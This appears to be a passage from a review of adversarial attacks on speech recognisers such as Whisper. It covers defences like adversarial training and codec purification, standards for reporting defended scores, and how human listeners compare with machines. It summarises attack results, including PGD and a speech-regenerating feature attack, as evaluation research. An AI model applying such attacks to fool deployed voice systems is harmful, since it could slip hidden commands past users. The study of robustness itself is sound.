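Prescott and colleagues, who show these rates only in graphs, found that at ε = 0.005 SoftVQ-PGD produced substantially higher WERs than the other two attacks when the codec used few or a moderate number of codebooks. With SoftVQ-PGD, a moderate number largely lost its advantage, and the WER often levelled off or fell as they added codebooks, though DAC with Whisper was an exception. An operator who chose the number of codebooks from the PGD results would be optimising it against an attacker who didn't know about the codec.

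The SoftVQ-PGD results aren't worst-case estimates either, as Prescott and colleagues say. They used the same temperature schedule for every codec and started each search only once.

Some processing may give real protection. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on image classifiers protected by compression, and found that compression models which reconstructed realistic images were much harder to defeat, even with strong adaptive attacks. It concluded that this was not because the gradients were useless to the attacker. We don't yet know whether the same holds for speech codecs, and a low WER under one adaptive attack isn't enough to show that it does.

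### Adversarial training

The fourth defence changes the recogniser itself. Adversarial training attacks the model during training and teaches it to transcribe the result correctly:

minimise over the weights θ: the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Adversarial training usually uses PGD to search for the perturbation that maximises the loss on each training example. This adds a lot of computation, since ten PGD steps per example require about ten extra forward and backward passes through the model. According to *TransferBreaker*, fine-tuning a recogniser this way is the most widely used general defence.

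Liao and colleagues tested several adversarially trained versions of Whisper small on LibriSpeech. The table compares the simplest version with AudioPure, which adds noise to the audio and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of generative network.

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.72% | 6.17% |
| PGD | 61.06% | 8.69% | 8.38% |
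| PGD with momentum | 77.65% | 16.20% | 27.33% |
| PGD with momentum and variance tuning | 78.84% | 30.29% | 42.38% |
| Short muting sound | 99.52% | 6.11% | 6.80% |
| Feature attack | 75.43% | 71.26% | 70.86% |

With the PGD defence, WER was 8.7% under attack and one point worse on clean speech. Liao and colleagues built all the attacks on the undefended Whisper small, and nobody attacked the retrained weights directly, so 8.7% measures how well old perturbations transfer to a retrained model. In the earlier comparison from *TransferBreaker*, attacks built directly on a defended Whisper medium caused more than twice the WER of attacks built on the public model.

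PGD understated the adversarially trained model's vulnerability even when the attacker had no access to its weights. Adding momentum and variance tuning to the attack more than tripled that model's WER, but raised the undefended model's by less than a third.

The feature attack, which regenerates the speech instead of adding noise to it, remained almost as effective against defended recognisers. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the defences being designed for limited changes to the waveform, because regenerated speech exceeds that limit. The result was similar in Mandarin, where the adversarially trained model had a character error rate of 15% under PGD and 67% under the feature attack.

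Purification gives similarly uneven results. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) reports that AudioPure was the best defence against its new attack, leaving a WER of 21.6%. A conventional noise-removal model left Whisper with a WER of 96.8%.

Some older evidence for adversarial training comes from extremely small perturbations. *MIXPGD* (2023) tested several training methods at ε = 0.00004, little more than one quantisation step of a 16-bit recording. Under one attack, its own method gave a WER about 4 points lower than ordinary PGD training did. This is weak evidence about performance at ε = 0.001, which is 25 times as large.

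Training on ordinary noise may be a defence that takes less computation. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, trained four kinds of recogniser with and without added background noise, echo and changes of speed. Training with these additions made the recognisers more robust to attacks as well as to noise.

### What a defended score has to disclose

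The table sets out the conditions behind some of these results. The clean column gives the WER before and after the defence.

| Defended system | What the attacker could use | Steps | Budget | Clean WER | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper base, noise with σ = 0.02 | The model; treatment of the noise not stated | 200 | SNR of 35 dB | 3.4% to 9.6% | WER of 35.6% |
| Whisper base, neural codecs | The model and codec, with a poor gradient | 100 | ε = 0.005 | 5.25% before; after, only in a graph | WER of about 7% |
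| Whisper small, adversarial training | Only the undefended model | 50 | ε = 0.02 | 4.75% to 5.72% | WER of 8.7% |
| Kaldi, Dompteur with m = 14 | Everything | Up to 2,000, with four step sizes | No limit | 5.9% to 7.8% | No success in 50 targeted attacks |

The last column does not fairly rank the three Whisper defences, because its two lowest error rates come from an attack that barely raised its loss and one that never used the defended model. Researchers who publish a score should therefore state whether the attacker had the defended weights, the processing and its settings, and how the attack obtained a gradient through each part. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to such tests, recommends giving the attack access to the full defence.

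The evaluator should report the number of attack steps, the step sizes, the random starts and, for a randomised defence, the number of noise draws per step, and should show that the loss had stopped rising. The evaluator can also raise the perturbation budget far beyond what listeners would tolerate. With no limit, an attacker can replace the speech entirely, so if the WER stays low even then, the search is broken. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs, such as a single-step attack that beats a many-step one, or random sampling that finds errors where the gradient attack finds none.

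Testing a defence at one perturbation budget is rarely enough. The PGD audio in the adversarial-training test, at ε = 0.02, was probably noisy enough for people to notice, and the test included no smaller perturbations that they might have missed. Plotting WER against perturbation size for the recogniser with and without the defence, on the same recordings, would show whether the defence helps when the perturbation is hard to hear.

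The errors a defence adds on clean speech affect every user, including those whom nobody attacks, so a defended recogniser's score has to include them. Smoothing with σ = 0.02 raised Whisper base's clean WER by 6.2 points and lowered its WER under attack at 35 dB by 54.7 points. It therefore lowers the average error only if more than about 10% of recordings are attacked. An operator guarding against one disastrous command might still accept a higher average error.

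## Human listeners as the comparison

A claim that an attack is imperceptible is partly a claim about people, who are supposed to understand a recording that the recogniser gets wrong. Evaluators need to measure three things to test it:

- **Detection:** whether listeners can tell that the recording has been altered.
- **Transcription:** whether they can still write down the words.
- **Pattern of failure:** whether people and recognisers struggle under the same conditions and make the same kinds of mistake.

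Success on one listening test doesn't imply success on another. People can understand speech despite noise they clearly hear, and they can notice nothing wrong with a clip even though the attack has changed a word.

### Transcribing attacked speech

Schönherr and colleagues had the same listeners transcribe clean and attacked sentences, and the error rates were almost identical. Two other studies also asked people to transcribe attacked audio, but neither reports how accurately their listeners transcribed clean audio.

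In *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018) attacked DeepSpeech and Kaldi using only the transcripts these systems produced. They used an evolutionary search to add noise to 100 short Common Voice recordings, aiming to change the transcript a lot while changing the sound very little. Twenty-seven people then transcribed a sample of the attacked clips.

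The paper gives a mean word error rate (WER) of 1.5 for the listeners and 3.7 to 5.4 for the recognisers under untargeted attacks. As ratios, these would be 150% and 370% to 540%, which is implausible for the listeners because more than 80% of them needed little or no effort to understand the speech. The figures are probably word errors per clip, since the paper also describes transcripts as being a number of words away from their targets. At about five words per clip, the WER would then be roughly 30% for the listeners and 74% to 108% for the recognisers.

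Khare and colleagues conclude that people noticed no significant difference between the attacked and original clips. The transcription test can't show this without a human score for the originals, because an error rate of 30% might reflect either unclear recordings or damage from the attack. The analysis also covers only 225 responses, although 27 people with 24 clips each could have given 648.

In a separate detection test, people told original and attacked clips apart 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But when asked whether the attacked clips sounded artificial or altered, 27% said they heard ticks in the background. The attacked audio had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.98 with the original, which corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 12 to 14 dB if the added noise was unrelated to the speech. Noise at that level is usually audible in a clean recording, though background noise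 in the originals may have hidden some of it.

Liao and colleagues report a much larger gap between people and machines. The ten volunteers who judged their feature attack also transcribed attacked speech, and had a WER of 5.47%, compared with 75.43% for Whisper small. Human transcription matters more for this attack than for added noise, because regenerating the speech could have changed the words. The volunteers' low error rate shows that the words mostly stayed the same.

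It is less clear whether the attack made the speech slightly harder for people to understand. The paper doesn't give the volunteers' error rate on clean speech, their first languages, the number of clips they transcribed or how often they could replay them. The volunteers also compared clean and attacked versions of some clips in the detection test, so they may have remembered the words if they transcribed any of the same clips afterwards. Whisper's figure comes from 999 recordings, and the volunteers may have transcribed an easier selection.

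These gaps don't change the main result. If the volunteers' true error rate were three times as high, about 16%, it would still be almost 60 points lower than Whisper's. But with only ten volunteers and no control test on clean audio, the study can't show whether the attack has no effect on listeners or adds an error or two per hundred words.

### Ordinary noise

Whisper fails on attacked speech, but it can transcribe other difficult speech at least as well as people do. Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, compared native British English listeners with the base and large versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. The recordings contained pub noise or steady noise with the spectrum of speech, and some of the speakers wore face masks. Whisper large did better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where they were level.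 The listeners did better than the other three models.

The University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* tested Whisper large-v3 on sentences in which each word was hard to predict from those before it. Whisper therefore couldn't have beaten the human listeners just by guessing from context.

In *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*, Kim, Chernyak and colleagues (2024) tested four recognisers on noisy recordings of people speaking a second language. Only Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners.

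In a 2026 study of noise-removal software, de Oliveira and colleagues asked 20 people to transcribe clean and noisy English sentences. The noisy recordings had SNRs between −2.5 and 10 dB. The table gives word accuracy (1 − WER), with negative values set to zero.

| Listener or recogniser | Clean speech | Noisy speech | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 9.5 |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 2.0 |
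| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 4.0 |
| Whisper base | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 96.1% | 70.2% | 25.9 |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 36.4 |

Typing and spelling mistakes may explain part of Parakeet and Whisper turbo's lead over people, who made errors even on clean speech. But noise also increased the two recognisers' word errors by less than it increased people's. The paper's conclusion that Parakeet and Whisper beat people in all settings is slightly too strong, because Whisper base was slightly less accurate than people on noisy speech. The human figure for noisy speech comes from only 60 transcripts, three per person.

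*Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, November 2026) found that Whisper transcribed noisy speech about as accurately as typical listeners. The study mixed 40 Arabic sentences with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. Sighted listeners with normal hearing got 95% of the words right at 10 dB and 60% at −10 dB, while Whisper got 94% and 55%. The difference between the sighted listeners and the recognisers was not statistically significant. At −10 dB, ten blind listeners got 85% right, and ten people with hearing loss, tested without their hearing aids, got 25%.

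The exact rates are doubtful because the paper's tables conflict. They list an overall error rate of 40% for sighted listeners at −10 dB, but 32% on commands and 18% on questions, the only two kinds of sentence in the test. The differences between groups of listeners still matter, because the choice of group can determine whether people or Whisper appear to do better.

### Tests in which people did better

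Three studies from 2025 found that people transcribed speech more accurately than recognisers did. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*, Janak, Dozier and colleagues (2025) asked 29 crowd workers to write down licence plates from simulated emergency radio messages. A synthetic voice spelled out each plate in words such as "Alpha" and "Bravo", and transmission errors then damaged the audio. The workers heard each message once. Whisper medium and large matched the workers only at the mildest level of damage, and even then not on every type of radio encoding. The workers did significantly better in all other comparisons.

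The task suited people in at least one respect, because listeners who know that a licence plate has few possible words can choose among them while they listen. Whisper transcribed the message without that information, and a separate program then matched its words to the radio alphabet. A plate also has no sentence context. *Whisper automatic speech recognition and humans are similarly sensitive to accents* reports that Whisper benefited from any sentence context, while people benefited only when the sentence made the word highly predictable. On isolated words, people did slightly better than Whisper's large model.

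Noever and McKee (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox*, used clips resembling the audio puzzles that websites use to block bots, with overlapping voices, heavy noise, reversed speech and other distortions. Nine volunteers solved 52% of the puzzles they were given. The best model, a version of GPT-4 that accepts audio, solved 6.9%, and Whisper base solved 4.6%. The volunteers and models apparently got different sets, since the paper mentions 23 puzzles for the volunteers and 131 for the models. Some puzzles also asked for the words of one particular speaker, and an ordinary recogniser has no way to identify which speaker is meant. One passage in the paper describes human performance as near-perfect, which contradicts the 52% result.

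Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, used sentences from hearing tests to measure Whisper's speech reception threshold, the signal-to-noise ratio at which a listener gets half the words right. On unpredictable American English sentences without echo, the largest model performed like a person with mild hearing loss. Its threshold was 4.9 dB worse in German, so the speech needed about three times as much power relative to the noise. In echoing rooms, Whisper's threshold was at least 5.9 dB worse than people's.

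Hoffner and colleagues tested the room conditions in German, so this gap partly reflects Whisper's weaker German. They estimate that in American English, without echo, the same model could do better than people with normal hearing. Listeners can also separate a voice from noise coming from another direction by using differences in the sound reaching each ear, whereas Whisper's software reduces the recording to one channel.

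Whisper therefore did best on English sentences in added noise, a condition well represented in its training data, and worst on unusual distortions, rooms and tasks. The ranking of people and machines changed from test to test, even though none of these disturbances was chosen to make a particular recogniser fail.

### Fragments and inventions

People and recognisers can have the same error rate but make different mistakes. The University of Zurich's account describes three patterns in Patman and Chodroff's transcripts:

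- People almost always wrote grammatical text, but often left fragments instead of trying to supply every word.
- wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish in the hardest conditions.
- Whisper tended to write complete, grammatical sentences, but filled gaps with wrong information.

Aldholmi found a similar difference in Arabic. Sighted listeners mostly omitted words, substituted fewer, and inserted the fewest, while Whisper omitted few words but substituted and inserted many. De Oliveira and colleagues found that the Whisper models omitted the fewest words of all the recognisers and, at low SNRs, inserted the most. Kim and colleagues also found that Whisper's responses differed substantially from people's, especially in louder noise, even though it was at least as accurate.

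WER doesn't capture this difference. Suppose noise covers "kitchen light" in "turn the kitchen light off". A person might write "turn the … off", which has two deletions. Whisper might write "turn the heating right off", which has two substitutions. Both transcripts have a WER of 40%, but only the person's shows that something is missing.

The instructions may explain part of the difference. De Oliveira and colleagues told people to mark speech they couldn't understand, whereas Whisper's decoder normally continues with the most probable words. People would make more substitutions if they had to guess every word, and a recogniser would make more deletions if it left out low-confidence words, so a machine might be able to produce the human pattern.

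Under attack, Whisper invents fluent text, as it does in heavy noise. In *TransferBreaker*, a subtitle credit replaced a Portuguese sentence, but the perturbation that caused this was much quieter than the noise in these tests. Someone who reads only the transcript can't tell whether an attack, noise or a spontaneous failure produced the invented text.

### Conditions that defeat people and machines

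People and machines also tend to find the same noisy recordings difficult. Across the clean, noisy and noise-reduced clips that de Oliveira and colleagues tested, people's accuracy on a clip correlated with Whisper turbo's at 0.85 and with wav2vec 2.0's at 0.73. All the noise-removal programs made the speech harder for both people and Whisper turbo to transcribe. This similarity did not hold under the feature attack, where the volunteers transcribed the speech easily but Whisper small got most of the words wrong.

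In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) looked systematically for such breaks. They cut recordings into short segments, altered each segment, and compared the error curves of several recognisers with published results for people. The recognisers predate Whisper but include a transformer trained first on unlabelled speech, as wav2vec 2.0 was.

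Several of the accuracy curves for people and recognisers had similar shapes. Both could recognise the words when speech was cut into segments of up to about 50 milliseconds and each segment was played backwards. Neither could when the audio samples were shuffled within windows of about two milliseconds. Both also handled moderate changes of speed, and did worse on sped-up speech than on slowed-down speech.

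People and recognisers differed when noise or silence replaced parts of the recording. People understand speech well at some lengths of interruption and badly at others, and only some of the recognisers showed a similar pattern. The difference was clearest when Adolfi and colleagues sped speech up, cut it into pieces and put silences between them. People struggle with very fast speech, but can understand much of it when the silences restore roughly the original timing. The silences helped none of the recognisers, and longer silences made them perform worse.

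Adolfi and colleagues point out that the curves for people and machines may be similar simply because of where speech carries its information, so the similarity doesn't prove that both process speech in the same way. We also can't use their experiments to predict how Whisper would handle the silences, because it was trained on far more varied audio. But the experiments do show that a person or machine that is robust to one disturbance is not necessarily robust to another.

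### Nobody has attacked the listener

It is tempting to conclude from attacked speech that people are robust and recognisers are not. But the attacks searched for the recogniser's weaknesses, not the listener's. Let f be the recogniser, h a listener and δ_f the perturbation that the attack found for f. The studies compare

WER(f(x + δ_f), y) with WER(h(x + δ_f), y)

For the listener, this is a transfer test. As with Whisper small, a low error rate in such a test is weak evidence of robustness. The equivalent of a white-box result for people would be

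the maximum of WER(h(x + δ), y) over every δ within the budget

Nobody can run projected gradient descent (PGD) on a listener, because a person provides no gradient. A search that used only people's transcripts would be possible in principle, but if each query took 30 seconds, the 30,000 queries that Occam used per recording would take 250 hours. Listeners would also remember the sentence, so the search would need a new person for nearly every query.

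Comparing Whisper's accuracy under adversarial perturbations with people's accuracy in ordinary noise can make people look far more robust than the evidence supports. PGD made Whisper base get about 80% of its words wrong at an SNR of 40 dB, while Aldholmi's sighted listeners still got 60% right at −10 dB. Relative to the speech, the noise had 100,000 times the energy of the perturbation. But Whisper got 55% right in that same noise, so most of the apparent difference comes from the difference between the tests.

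Even without searching for people's weaknesses, an evaluator has good reason to expect them to withstand an imperceptible perturbation, because a sound that causes no response in the ear can't change the words a listener hears. But this follows largely from how the evaluator sets the perturbation budget. A limit based on human hearing rules out changes that people are sensitive to, but allows changes that only the recogniser responds to.

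Conversely, an attacker can remove features that people need but the recogniser ignores. *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016) did this to spoken commands for CMU Sphinx, an older recogniser. Sphinx still recognised the commands, but no listener could transcribe them. If the evaluator measured the size of a change by its effect on the recogniser's features, people, not the recogniser, would fail under a small perturbation.

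### How the question changes the result

Even the claim that people couldn't understand those commands depends on how researchers test listeners. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, generated new commands with the same method and gave people choices instead of asking for a transcript. They preregistered and ran five experiments, each with 100 online participants. The last column corrects for guessing, as did the earlier estimate for Qin and colleagues' listeners.

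| Task | Correct answers (50% expected from guessing) | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which clip contains speech, when the other is the same clip reversed | 70.6% | 41% |
| Decide whether a single clip contains speech | 62.2% | 24% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% | 35% |
| The same, with the choices hidden until the clip ends | 67.8% | 36% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum such as "six minus two" | 64.6% | 29% |

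The sums are the strongest evidence that people understood whole messages. In the phrase tests, a participant could choose "milk" after hearing only "crying". Someone who heard only "plus" could also do better than chance on the sums by choosing the larger number. Lepori and Firestone therefore checked the trials where this strategy would fail, and people still got 67.8% right.

After the correction for guessing, though, people understood fewer than a third of the sums. For the phrase tests, Lepori and Firestone used the 20 clips that earlier participants had most accurately classified as speech. They didn't ask their own participants for free transcripts, so the contrast with 0% relies on the earlier study, which used different phrases. The experiments show partial understanding that a transcription test missed, but they don't show that the commands were easy to understand.

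The speech in the clips was also badly distorted, so the percentages don't apply to faint perturbations. But Qin and colleagues' detection results also depended on which question listeners were asked, so the lesson about test design still holds.

An evaluator should choose the test that the claim is most likely to fail. If the claim is that people can't hear a perturbation, listeners should be able to compare the perturbed recording directly with the clean one. If the claim is that people still understand the speech, free transcription is suitable because it is harder than choosing between answers. If the claim is that people can't understand a hidden command, free transcription is too hard, and listeners' failure to transcribe the command is only weak evidence for the claim.

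The same applies to machines. An attacked recogniser might output the wrong sentence while still giving the correct one a higher probability than an unrelated sentence. If people choose between two sentences, the evaluator could make Whisper choose between the same two by comparing

log P(correct sentence | x + δ) with log P(other sentence | x + δ)

Otherwise the person gets a multiple-choice question and the recogniser has to write the answer. The scores may then differ because of the tasks.

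### A fair comparison

A human score from one study and a machine score from another are rarely comparable. *Employing Deep Learning Model to Evaluate Speech Information in Acoustic Simulations* used Whisper to study simulated hearing implants, but published studies with human listeners differed in their sentences, noise, sound processing and training. The researchers had to rerun Whisper under the conditions of two of those studies to make a more valid comparison.

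A fair test of attacked speech could work as follows:

1. Choose the recordings before running the attack, and give people and recognisers exactly the same files, including those on which the attack failed.
2. Prepare a clean version, an attacked version and a version with random noise of the same SNR and a similar spectrum. If the attack regenerates speech, also include audio that has passed through the vocoder without an attack.
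3. Recruit people who don't know about the attack, and report their first language, hearing and equipment. Each person should hear only one version of any sentence, with the versions divided evenly among listeners.
4. Ask for a transcript after one play. Then allow replays and ask for a second transcript.
5. Use different people for the detection test, because hearing the clean version gives away the words. Include some pairs of identical clips to measure false alarms.
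6. Apply the same text cleaning, WER formula and any cap to human and machine transcripts. Count marked gaps as deletions, and report each type of error separately.

Recording both transcripts avoids having to decide whether replays are fair. Aldholmi allowed unlimited replays because a recogniser receives the whole recording as a stable file, but acknowledges that repeated listening also lets people use memory and learn. In real use, a person may hear a sentence only once. According to an article in the AAAI's online magazine, quick and thorough human transcriptions can have very different WERs, so all versions should come with the same instructions and time limit.

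The clean and control versions allow the evaluator to calculate how much more the attack harms the machine:

extra harm = (machine WER, attacked − control) − (human WER, attacked − control)

For the feature attack, the vocoder alone gave Whisper small a WER of 6.6%, so the attack added about 69 points. The corresponding increase for the volunteers is unknown because their WER on vocoder-only speech is missing. If that WER was 5%, the attack would have raised Whisper's WER by about 68 points more than theirs. The random-noise comparison instead tests whether the perturbation's design or only its loudness caused the damage.

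The number of listeners depends on how small an effect the evaluator wants to detect. If each person's WER on a clip typically varies by s points and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

transcripts. With s = 12 and d = 2, n is about 560. Ten listeners would have to transcribe 56 clips per version, and even that would be too few, because transcripts by the same person aren't independent. Detecting a 20-point difference would take only about six transcripts per version by the same formula, so a small study can reveal a large failure but can't show that an attack leaves human understanding unchanged.
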